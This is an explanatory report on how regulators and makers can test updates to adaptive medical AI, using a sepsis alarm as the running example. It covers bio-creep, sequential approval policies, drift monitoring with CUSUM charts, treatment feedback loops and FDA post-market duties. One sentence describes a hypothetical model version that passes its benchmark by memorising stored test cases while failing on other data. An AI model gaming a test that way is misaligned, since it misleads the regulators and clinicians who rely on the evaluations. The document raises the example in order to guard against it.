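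This reply is convincing for new inputs, new patient groups and new claims. It is less relevant to a model that learns automatically from a fixed set of inputs, because the guidance already allows makers to propose that. The greater obstacle for such a model is the small number of cases. A hospital with 300 sepsis cases a year sees fewer than one a day, so if its alarm changed every night, there would be almost no new evidence on whether the last change had helped. Forty such hospitals would together see about 33 cases a day. An alarm with 80% sensitivity would miss six or seven of them on average, and one with 76% would miss about eight, a difference too small to notice from one day to the next.

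Allowing nightly updates would therefore do little to improve a sepsis alarm. It could help more with a device that gets quick and plentiful feedback, such as one that predicts a patient's blood pressure a few minutes ahead and can check thousands of predictions a day.

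## Testing whether an update is an improvement

The sepsis alarm's change control plan would let its maker release 20 quarterly updates in five years based on the maker's own tests. A test that is reliable for one update can be unreliable across 20, because the small losses in performance it permits can add up or a bad version can eventually pass by luck.

### How errors add up

Suppose the maker measures each version by its AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the alarm ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The maker allows each update to lower the AUC by up to 0.01, so that it can release updates that are useful in other ways, such as accepting a new blood analyser. If it compares each version only with its predecessor, 20 updates could lower the AUC by 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, from 0.85 to 0.65, even if every test result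 was correct. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same thing can happen if each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one.

A test can also pass a bad update by mistake. If this happens 5% of the time, independently for each update, the chance of passing at least one of 20 bad updates is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If only five of the 20 were bad, the chance would be 23%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the general formula for AI agents that analyse data. If each of G bad updates passes independently with probability η, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − η)^G.

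The FDA recommends that modification protocols also compare each version with the original. This prevents a gradual loss of performance, but a bad update can still pass a test by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide a 5% risk equally among all 20 tests, so that each has at most a 0.25% chance of passing a bad update.

The stricter tests reject more good updates. Suppose the eight test hospitals in the maker's plan supply 600 sepsis cases a quarter, and the old and new versions disagree about 30 of them. The allowed loss of sensitivity is 3 percentage points, or 18 cases. At the 5% level, the new version passes if it misses at most about nine more cases than the old one. At the 0.25% level, it passes if it misses at most about three more. A new version exactly as good as the old one would pass the first test 95% of the time but the second only 68% of the time.

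### Approval as a series of tests

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treated approval as online hypothesis testing, in which tests arrive one after another and the limit on errors covers the whole series. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure, such as sensitivity or specificity, and no worse than a set margin on the others. They compared six policies:

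- *Fixed* keeps the original model.
- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the original model, with a 5% error rate.
- *Reset* tests each update against the version in use, with a 5% error rate.
- *BAC* (bad approval count) limits the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of updates.
- *BABR* (bad approval and benchmark ratios) limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements.

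Under BAC, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so a slow decline counts as an error. Feng and colleagues allowed 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 updates, which is nearly four years for a quarterly product. Each candidate uses part of this allowance, and the maker can use that part again once the candidate leaves the window. The candidate must pass a comparison with every previously approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, each comparison can use the candidate's whole share of the allowance.

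BABR also returns some of the budget whenever a version proves better than the last proven improvement. Feng and colleagues reward proven improvements rather than approvals because a maker could easily accumulate approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

The table gives sensitivity in three of their simulations, each run 50 times with a margin of 5 percentage points. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

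| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse (final) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (final) | Training data grow (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching each time. Reset approved about nine of these models and ended roughly 7 points below the original on both measures. Baseline did poorly in the second simulation because the original model was weak, so a version could pass even if it was much worse than the one in use. In the third simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95 to 96%, but BAC and BABR took longer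 to get there than Blind because they control errors.

These guarantees depend on the patient population staying the same. In a further simulation, which of two models was better kept changing over time, and BAC averaged about 69% sensitivity, compared with 71% for never updating. BAC and BABR also cannot control errors indefinitely without delaying too many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could analyse a product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

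### Approval when patients change

Some statistical methods give guarantees that hold however the patient population changes, even if an opponent designed the change to make the model fail. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, found these methods too cautious for hospitals, where changes that damaging are rare. The methods also guarantee only that the approved models will perform nearly as well as the best available sequence of updates, which may itself be poor.

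Feng's compromise assumes a limit on how much any model's error can grow from one period to the next. It also lets the software abstain from a prediction, for a fixed penalty. The method runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious ones to blind approval, and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. If patients change so much that no version performs well, the method learns to abstain more often. For the sepsis alarm, abstaining would mean showing no score and leaving the assessment to the ward staff.

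The guarantee is that average error will not exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a margin, but this limit is loose in practice. In the simulations, Feng set the penalty equal to the original model's error and the margin at 60% of that penalty, so the guarantee would have held even if average error had been 60% above the original model's. Actual results were much better, and the version that combined 12 policies matched or beat the best single policy in all four simulations.

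Feng also tested the method on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. The model predicted death in hospital and was due for retraining every quarter. The locked model's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The average score was 0.075 with blind approval and about 0.08 with Feng's method. Blind approval did best because the patient population changed slowly and retraining usually helped, but a hospital could not have known that in advance. The database shifts dates at random to protect privacy, which may have hidden some sudden changes.

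Both of Feng's approaches assume the maker learns the correct outcome for a representative sample of patients. This is a strong assumption for sepsis because early treatment can change what the record later shows.

### Why reused test records flatter a model

Suppose the maker trains 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the version in use, and tests them on the same 600 sepsis cases. If each candidate disagrees with the current version on 30 cases, and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to find about ten more cases on average. The maker would then report a gain of 1.7 percentage points that does not exist. Testing a single candidate would give an unbiased result, but picking the best of 20 and reporting its score from the same test introduces bias.

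Reusing the same records every quarter has a similar effect, even if the maker tests only one candidate each time. Developers keep the changes that raised the score and drop the others, so the model gradually adapts to those particular patients. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case, a version that would pass the benchmark every time because it gives the right answer for every stored test case, but gives the wrong answer for all other data.

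Fresh records solve this problem, but labeling them takes a lot of clinicians' time. The eight test hospitals admit 20,000 patients a quarter. If two clinicians label each admission, as the plan requires, and each review takes ten minutes, a single update requires about 6,700 hours of their time. Sun and colleagues avoid this labeling by simulating new data for every test, which works because they test statistical decisions under conditions they can specify exactly. Nobody can specify how sepsis cases arise precisely enough to simulate test data for the alarm.

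### BRIDGE

BRIDGE is a rule for accepting or rejecting an update using only the labelled records a maker already has. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared it with the naive rule of accepting any update that scores better on the validation data. It has three parts:

1. **Cross-fitting.** The rule divides the labelled records into three groups, picks the best candidate using two of them and measures its gain on the third. It does this three times, so that each group serves once as the judge, and then pools the results.
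2. **A bootstrap lower bound.** It resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and takes the 5th percentile of the gain, a deliberately pessimistic estimate.
3. **A margin.** It accepts the update only if this pessimistic estimate exceeds 0.005, or half a percentage point on most measures.

In the standard setup, Sunaryono fitted the models on 630 records and set aside another 1,800 for the rule to choose among and judge 173 candidates. Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on separate records and counted it as a false improvement if it did no better there than the existing model.

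On 11 datasets not used to develop BRIDGE, false improvements fell from 19.1% of accepted updates under the naive rule to 1.1%. On 12 retrospective clinical tasks, they fell from 20.0% to 0%. Across all the data collections, 38 to 64% of updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. On the clinical tasks, it kept 80% of the naive rule's updates whose real gain exceeded the margin. On the 11 new datasets, it kept only 42% of them, accepting 24.9 per 100 decisions compared with the naive rule's 59.5. Setting aside a third of the records only for testing was just as safe on those datasets, with 1.3% false improvements, but it accepted only 13.9 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 25.8 for BRIDGE.

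The lower bound accounted for most of the reduction in false improvements. Without cross-fitting, the other two parts still kept false improvements to 2.7% on the new datasets, compared with 1.1% with all three, and that difference could be due to chance. A maker could therefore get much of the benefit by requiring a clear gain.

The clinical result is weaker than the 0% figure suggests. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the naive rule's false improvements were in two of them, both US health surveys. When Sunaryono treated the source as the unit of analysis, the reduction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks had also failed its preset criterion, and this second run used a different main measure.

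The candidates also differed from a quarterly retraining because they were new decision thresholds and blends of models fitted on the same records. Part of the clinical gain came from correcting a threshold that had never suited the clinical goal, and the sepsis alarm's plan does not allow threshold changes. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates found 91 more true cases but raised 197 more false alarms.

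Sunaryono did not test BRIDGE on patients who change over time, and BRIDGE sets no limit on error across a series of updates to one model. It helps a maker choose among candidates when data are limited, but the maker still needs a way to guard against bio-creep.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Another way to save labels is to skip patients on whom the old and new versions agree. If both versions raise an alarm, or neither does, then both are right or both are wrong, so the patient's true diagnosis cannot show which version is more accurate. Balachandran (2026) turned this observation into a two-stage test in *Pay Only for Disagreement*.

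The first stage needs no labels because the software only counts how often the old and new versions disagree on the same patients. If they disagree about at most 0.5% of patients, the new version's accuracy can be at most 0.5 percentage points lower. In the second stage, experts label a sample of the disagreements until there is enough evidence to certify that any loss is below a tolerance or to warn that the new version is worse. The error limit holds even if the maker checks the results continuously and stops as soon as it has an answer, whereas an ordinary test would lose its guarantee.

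The number of labels needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε², where ρ is the rate of disagreement and ε is the tolerance. A method that ignores the disagreements needs a number that grows as ρ/ε², so at a disagreement rate of 2%, using them reduces the labels needed to about one-fiftieth. For the sepsis alarm, clinicians would review at most 400 of the quarter's 20,000 test admissions.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It certified 56% of harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen items. It detected 98.6% of harmful updates and raised no false alarms. The models classified text, documents and photographs, and none was a medical device.

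A single certificate is mathematically sound, but one for overall accuracy doesn't rule out a large loss of sensitivity to a rare disease. If two versions disagreed about only 50 of a hospital's 10,000 admissions, but all 50 were among its 300 sepsis cases and only the old version caught them, accuracy would fall by half a point but sensitivity by almost 17 points. To certify without labels that sensitivity had fallen by less than 3 points, the maker would need the versions to disagree about fewer than nine patients in 10,000, so it would usually have to pay to have the disagreements labeled. Even then it would learn only which version was better, not how sensitive either was, because nobody would review the patients both versions had missed.

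The method's guarantee depends on two other conditions that hospitals could easily break. The maker must decide which cases to label before it knows their outcomes. If it adds a chart because a doctor complained about a missed case, the guarantee no longer holds. The mix of patients must also stay broadly the same during the test. In simulations with sudden shifts, the method's confidence intervals missed the true value 15.9% of the time, above the 5% limit. Using only recent data reduced this to 6.5%.

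For a series of updates, Balachandran divides one error budget into smaller and smaller shares, as Sun and colleagues do. The kth update gets a share proportional to 1/k², and the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates there are. With a total of 5%, the first update gets 3% and the 20th gets 0.008%. The 20th would need only two to three times as many labels as the first, because the number of labels needed grows slowly as the share shrinks.

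This rules out false certificates, but it does not rule out bio-creep, as Balachandran claims it does. Each certificate allows a loss of just under one percentage point, so 20 correctly certified updates could lose nearly 20 points in total. To prevent this, the maker would also have to certify each version against the original.

### Separating a better model from easier patients

Fresh test records create a problem of their own, because this quarter's patients may be easier or harder to assess than last quarter's. The FDA scientists who studied catastrophic forgetting, Burgon and colleagues, proposed three measures to separate changes in the model from changes in the data. Write S(model, data) for a model's score on a test set, such as its AUC:

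- learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)
- potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)
- retention = a weighted average of S(new model, data) over all earlier test sets

Learning is the improvement on current patients due to the update. Potential is the loss the maker would have seen without an update, which indicates how much there is to regain. Recent test sets count more in retention. With the weights Burgon and colleagues used, each test set counts 61% as much as the next newer one.

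Here are some invented AUCs for the sepsis alarm:

| | First-quarter patients | Second-quarter patients |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Version 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Learning is 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03, so the update helped. Potential is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, because the second-quarter patients were harder. The apparent change always equals learning minus potential, here −0.02. A maker that compared only each version's AUC on its own quarter would therefore see a fall from 0.85 to 0.83 and might reject version 8. With only one earlier test set, retention is 0.84, so version 8 has lost very little on the earlier patients.

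Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that detects disease on chest X-rays. They simulated changes in the patient population by altering the mix of X-rays from two collections and two types of machine. At each of five steps, they used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, and repeated every experiment 25 times.

When one population gradually replaced another, potential was highest when the new population first appeared, and learning followed it closely. The model's overall score stayed fairly stable. In a second experiment, Burgon and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the network after the initial training. Learning then never reached potential, and the score fell at each step while retention held steady. The measures correctly showed that the model could not learn enough, rather than that it was forgetting.

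In the third experiment, three populations followed one another more quickly. The model scored best at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the score owed more to easier patients than to the update. At the next step a new population arrived, and the score fell even though learning was high. A maker that looked only at the score would have misjudged both updates.

These measures help explain a result but are not enough to decide whether a version should pass. Burgon and colleagues set no minimum for learning or retention and no limit on the rate of wrong approvals. The right level of retention depends on whether the hospital still treats the earlier kinds of patients. To measure retention, the maker must keep old test records, which the GDPR's storage limits and erasure requests can make difficult.

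### What FDA guidance asks for

FDA guidance does not appear to require any of these methods. Burgon and colleagues work for the agency, but they published their measures as research. Chakraborty (2026) argues in *Beyond P-Values* that the agency's documents on adaptive AI do not specify how makers should quantify safety and effectiveness over time. Chakraborty cites documents from 2021 and 2023, but the final guidance on change control plans goes further than these. Its advice on comparisons and test records addresses bio-creep and some of the bias from reused data.

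The guidance does not limit the total risk of a wrong approval across tests. A plan could allow a 5% error rate in every test and still follow the recommendations. The maker may also retrain after a failure and test again, which gives it another chance to pass by luck. If it tested up to three equally bad candidates in one quarter, each on fresh records, the chance of a wrong approval would be about 14% instead of 5%. A maker could prevent this by setting a limit on the total risk in its modification protocol and counting every attempt toward it, including the failed ones.

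## Detecting a decline in performance after deployment

Tests before release show how a version of the sepsis alarm performs on past patients, but drift can make that version worse after release. According to the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, the main way to detect such a decline is the "clinical intuition" of the doctors who use the model. MedTech Dive reported that ARPA-H called this method unreliable because a model may already have caused misdiagnoses by the time a doctor suspects a problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal statistical tests instead. Regulators want makers to monitor their devices but do not specify how to detect drift, as *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out.

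### Inputs and outcomes

Some methods monitor a model's input data and output scores. For the sepsis alarm, software could track the average lactate level, the share of missing blood tests, the delay before results arrive and the number of alarms per 100 patients. None of these measures requires a diagnosis, so a warning can come the same day.

Monitoring the inputs cannot show whether the alarm has become less accurate. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, the inputs will change a lot, but the alarm may work just as well. Concept drift is more dangerous because the inputs can look normal while the alarm misses more cases, for instance after a resistant infection spreads.

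The other family of methods compares predictions with what happened to patients. It can measure sensitivity, positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct) or calibration (whether about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop the condition). These measures show directly whether performance has declined, but only once the outcomes have been recorded. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems for 18 to 24 months. Sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to reach the records, and diagnoses in specialist clinics took two to eight weeks. Privacy law may also limit which outcomes the maker can see.

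### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the sepsis alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The maker wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of sepsis cases it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the original sensitivity (0.80), p₁ is the lower one (0.70), and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for those two error rates. The answer is 109 cases. A hospital with 300 cases a year would need more than four months to collect them.

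| | Fall to 70% (109 cases) | Fall to 76% (647 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, all patients | 4.4 months | 2.2 years |
| One hospital, a group with 10% of the cases | 3.6 years | 22 years |
| 40 hospitals, all patients | 3 days | 20 days |
| 40 hospitals, a group with 10% of the cases | 33 days | 6.5 months |

A hospital cannot check by itself whether the alarm has become worse for a small ethnic group or for transplant patients, because by the time it had enough cases, the maker would have released 14 more quarterly versions. Gilbert observed in 2021 that makers' usual follow-up takes months or years after a change to collect data on enough patients.

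Pooling data from 40 hospitals provides enough cases to detect a decline whose cause affects all of them, but it hides local failures. If sensitivity fell to 50% at one hospital because of a faulty data connection, the average across the 40 would fall by less than one percentage point.

### The CUSUM chart

A maker that waits for 109 cases learns nothing in the meantime, and one that repeats the test every week gets a new chance of a false alarm each time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this choice by updating a running score after every case:

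Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The score starts at zero and cannot go below it. The weight wₜ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest result is at 70% sensitivity than at 80%. A missed case adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and a case the alarm caught subtracts 0.13. Multiplying by about 7.5 gives simpler weights of +3 and −1. With these weights, ten cases lower the score by 2 on average at 80% sensitivity (two misses and eight catches) and raise it by 2 at 70% (three misses and seven catches).

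The maker investigates when the score reaches a chosen limit. A low limit detects a fall sooner but causes more false alarms. These are the averages for one hospital, starting from a score of zero:

| Limit | Time to a false alarm if sensitivity stays at 80% | Time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 555 cases (22 months) | 70 cases (3 months) |
| 30 | 2,650 cases (9 years) | 118 cases (5 months) |

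Raising the limit from 20 to 30 delays detection by two months but makes false alarms almost five times rarer. A maker monitoring 40 hospitals, each with its own chart and a limit of 20, would have to investigate nearly two false alarms a month.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, adapted the chart to monitor the calibration of models that keep changing. In its simplest form, their version takes the difference between each patient's outcome (1 or 0) and predicted risk, then finds the run of patients up to the present whose differences have the largest sum. The software sets the alarm limit by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays near a chosen level.

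In the simulations, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change in the patient population. After a smaller change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already restored the model's calibration, which is a good outcome. But retraining did not always keep a model calibrated. For one type of model, the chart raised alarms in 19% of runs in which the patients had not changed, above the target of 10%.

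Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on past records from a model that predicts nausea after surgery. When the model was locked, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. When they retrained the model every ten patients, the chart detected no loss of calibration, but the model was still weak, with an AUC of 0.63.

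The method requires separate patients for retraining and monitoring. In the nausea test, 60% of patients were used for monitoring. With the same split, a hospital would have only 15 sepsis cases a month for monitoring the alarm, and collecting 109 would take more than seven months.

### When treatment changes the outcome

The calculations so far assume that the records show who would have developed sepsis, which is no longer true once doctors act on the alarm. Suppose the alarm flags 80 of 100 patients heading for sepsis and misses 20. If early treatment stops 40% of the flagged patients from becoming recorded cases, 32 cases disappear, leaving 48 flagged cases and 20 missed ones. Measured sensitivity is then 48/68, or 71%, although the model has not changed. The 32 patients whom the alarm helped most now count as false alarms. The 109-case test would wrongly report a decline about three-quarters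 of the time.

Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. In them, patients with certain vital signs usually stayed well because they were treated, but the model cannot account for the treatment. The retrained model therefore gives such patients lower risk scores. If those scores fall below the alarm threshold, doctors get no warning and such patients start developing sepsis again.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) used a published hospital model to simulate how treatment prompted by alerts affects measured performance. The simulation varied how often an alert led to extra treatment and how often that treatment worked. As both approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, while the model's real accuracy stayed the same. Treatment is never that effective, so the lowest figure is an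 extreme case, but the bias always grows as the model helps more patients.

A 2023 simulation by researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to test retraining. A model that predicts death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A new model for predicting death also lost 8 to 15% of its specificity if a model for kidney injury was already in use, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* Without that record, nobody can later tell which outcomes the model has altered.

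The feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if ECMO has improved.

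Accuracy alone does not show whether a deployed model is safe or harmful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can keep its accuracy after deployment while making patients worse off, and that a loss of accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping.

### Ways to recover the true performance

The most reliable remedy is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the alarm's accuracy on them. To collect 109 sepsis cases this way, a hospital would have to suppress about 87 correct alarms. If treatment would have prevented 40% of those 87 cases, about 35 patients would develop sepsis because of the test. Withholding alerts for only a tenth of patients would spread these cases over three and a half years without reducing their number. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder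 to justify once the alarm is part of standard care.

A hospital that pauses the whole program may also have to send home or reassign the staff who respond to the predictions, as Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*. A randomized trial avoids this, but the usual analysis measures accuracy only on the untreated patients. Their method also uses the treated patients, giving each one a weight based on how likely the outcome would have been without treatment. In their experiments, it picked the better of two models more reliably than the usual analysis did. It could reduce the number of patients who have to go without alerts, though some still would have to.

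Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole wards or hospitals, which also shows whether the model improves patients' health. Such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. If a product is updated quarterly, the tested version would no longer be in use.

**Causal adjustment.** A hospital can instead estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back. In terms of case counts, the formula of Ansari and colleagues is

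sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In a year when 300 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, the alarm misses 60. If treatment prevents 96 of the other 240 cases, the hospital records 204 cases. The formula then gives the correct sensitivity, 1 − 60/(204 + 96), or 80%. But the hospital can't count prevented cases, so it has to estimate them from the rise in early treatment since it introduced the alarm and from the effect of that treatment. An estimate of 50 would give a sensitivity of 76%, and an estimate of 150 would give 83%.

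The effect of treatment is hard to estimate because doctors treat the sickest patients first, often for reasons that are not in the records. The method worked well in a simulation of a million patients, but no one can check whether real records contain every relevant factor. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, while the sepsis alarm rescores patients day and night.

If the model influences care only through its alerts, treatment does not distort outcomes among patients without an alert. A hospital can therefore track, without any adjustment, how many of these patients develop sepsis. A rise does not prove that the model has become worse, since sepsis may have become more common, but successful treatment cannot explain the rise.

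Feng and colleagues monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment. The result is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the treated and untreated would have fared equally well without treatment, or if any difference between them stays constant over time. But when doctors trust the model, they treat the patients at highest risk, who then drop out of the monitoring data. In simulations where drift mainly affected those patients, strong trust substantially delayed detection. Doctors' trust in a sepsis alarm could therefore hide a decline in its performance for the patients at highest risk.

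**Comparing patients near the threshold.** Another approach compares patients whose scores are just above the alarm threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as sick but trigger no alarm. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this to models and thresholds that change. For example, a patient with a 12% risk might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The method doesn't require withholding alerts at random, but it assumes that staff cannot influence which side of the threshold a patient falls on, and it provides little information about patients far above the threshold.

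Clinicians can read the charts of flagged patients and judge whether sepsis was developing before treatment began. This needs no experiment, but it takes a lot of their time, as labelling test records does. They also cannot know what would have happened without treatment, and a chart that mentions the alarm may influence their judgement. Reviewing only a sample of charts would take less time and is probably the most practical check for a single hospital.

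A maker can also limit the damage during retraining by keeping older records, including some from before the alarm. In a study of feedback loops cited in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of correction methods, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. However, old records do not reflect current practice.

These remedies are worth using only where predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that uses a set number of cases to give a yes-or-no answer on whether they do, and a version that repeats the test because the answer can change over time. If staff ignore an alarm, its predictions don't change outcomes, so the maker can use its measured sensitivity without correcting it.

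### Drift in deployed models

The best-known failures concern the Epic Sepsis Model. A 2021 evaluation found that the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and generated alerts on 18% of hospitalizations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. The University of Michigan Hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020 because COVID-19 was causing so many false alerts, according to *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023). *AI Gone Astray* (2022) trained new models on the inputs that Epic had published and tracked their performance over years of records from one hospital database. Their AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.20, mainly because US hospitals had switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015. Because these models were imitations, the result shows that a coding change can damage a model of this kind but doesn't measure how much Epic's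 own product declined.

Newer studies have measured drift in deployed models. Kopanitsa followed four systems, including a sepsis alert for emergency departments and wards. Nobody changed the alert's model, inputs or threshold during the study.

| Sepsis alert | Before deployment | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
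| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.41 |

A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions were too extreme, and a negative intercept means the model overestimated risk. Calibration worsened in the first six months, while the AUC barely changed. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have noticed the decline much later, even though the alert depends on whether the predicted risk crosses a threshold.

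Across the four systems, calibration declined most when more inputs were missing or late, and the decline was only weakly related to changes in patients' demographics. Missing and late inputs became more common before the decline or at the same time, which makes them useful early warnings, but they may not be its only cause. A model whose alerts lead to successful treatment would also seem to overestimate risk, and none of the study's indicators measured how many cases treatment had prevented.

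*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a much larger system, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the positive predictive value at the usual high-risk threshold fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by about 18,000. There was no significant drift before the pandemic.

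Most of this fall came from a drop in the outcome rate, not from the model becoming worse at ranking patients. The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the threshold still flagged the top 10% and sensitivity stayed at about 48%. At that sensitivity, flagging 10% of patients when 3.0% have the outcome gives a positive predictive value of 0.48 × 3.0/10, or 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. Staff still spent more time on patients who did not need it, but flagging fewer patients would have helped more directly than retraining.

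Some models decline very little. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* tested, in live use, a model that predicts death after surgery and found a statistically significant but modest drop in AUC. The drop may not be drift, because the original data included outpatients and the new data did not. These studies show that drift is common enough to justify monitoring but too irregular to predict from a model's age.

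### PRECISE-AI

ARPA-H's PRECISE-AI program aims to detect and correct such declines automatically. When ARPA-H announced the program, the FDA had authorized just over 950 AI devices. The program's manager was Berkman Sahiner, who co-authored the CUSUM study and the FDA's work on catastrophic forgetting.

The program has five parts, according to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*. The first extracts data from several sources to establish each patient's true diagnosis. The second monitors a model's performance against those diagnoses, looks for the cause of any decline, and suggests a correction or makes it automatically. The third develops ways to tell clinicians how uncertain a prediction is, the fourth shares data between institutions, and the fifth has an independent team verify the results.

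Each research team defines what counts as a decline for its own clinical use. According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, one measure of success is the time between the data shift that causes a decline and its detection. Researchers can measure this exactly in a simulation, where they choose the date of the shift. In a hospital, they often have to estimate the date afterwards, as with the nausea model.

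ARPA-H does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026. For models like the sepsis alarm, automatic correction will depend mainly on the first part of the program. If the system cannot distinguish prevented cases from false alarms, it will make a working model worse, and faster than quarterly retraining would.

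## What the FDA requires after a device is on the market

The FDA's general rules for marketed devices do not say how often the maker of the sepsis alarm must measure the alarm's sensitivity. Most of the duties begin when someone notices an injury or a fault, or makes a complaint, and a gradual decline in sensitivity may lead to none of these.

Suppose the alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at 40 US hospitals. Each has 300 sepsis cases a year, so the alarm now misses 90 of them instead of 60. Across the 40 hospitals, that is 1,200 more missed patients a year. These are the main duties that could bring the decline to light:

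| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report a death or serious injury (21 CFR 803) | Information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to it | Maker: 30 calendar days. Hospital: 10 work days |
| Report a malfunction (803) | The device malfunctioned, and a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury | Maker: 30 calendar days. Hospital: no duty |
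| Five-day report (803) | A reportable event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or the FDA asks for such reports | Maker: 5 work days |
| Report a correction or removal (806) | The maker acts to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation that may present one | 10 working days after the action starts |
| Surveillance study (section 522) | The FDA orders one | Plan within 30 days, start within 15 months |
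| Post-approval conditions | The FDA includes them in its approval order | As the order states |
| Quality system (820) | The maker sells the device | Continuous |

### Deaths, injuries and malfunctions

A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if information from any source reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to it. It must also investigate the cause of each event, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*. Hospitals have less time to report but fewer duties. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, they must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They may report malfunctions voluntarily.

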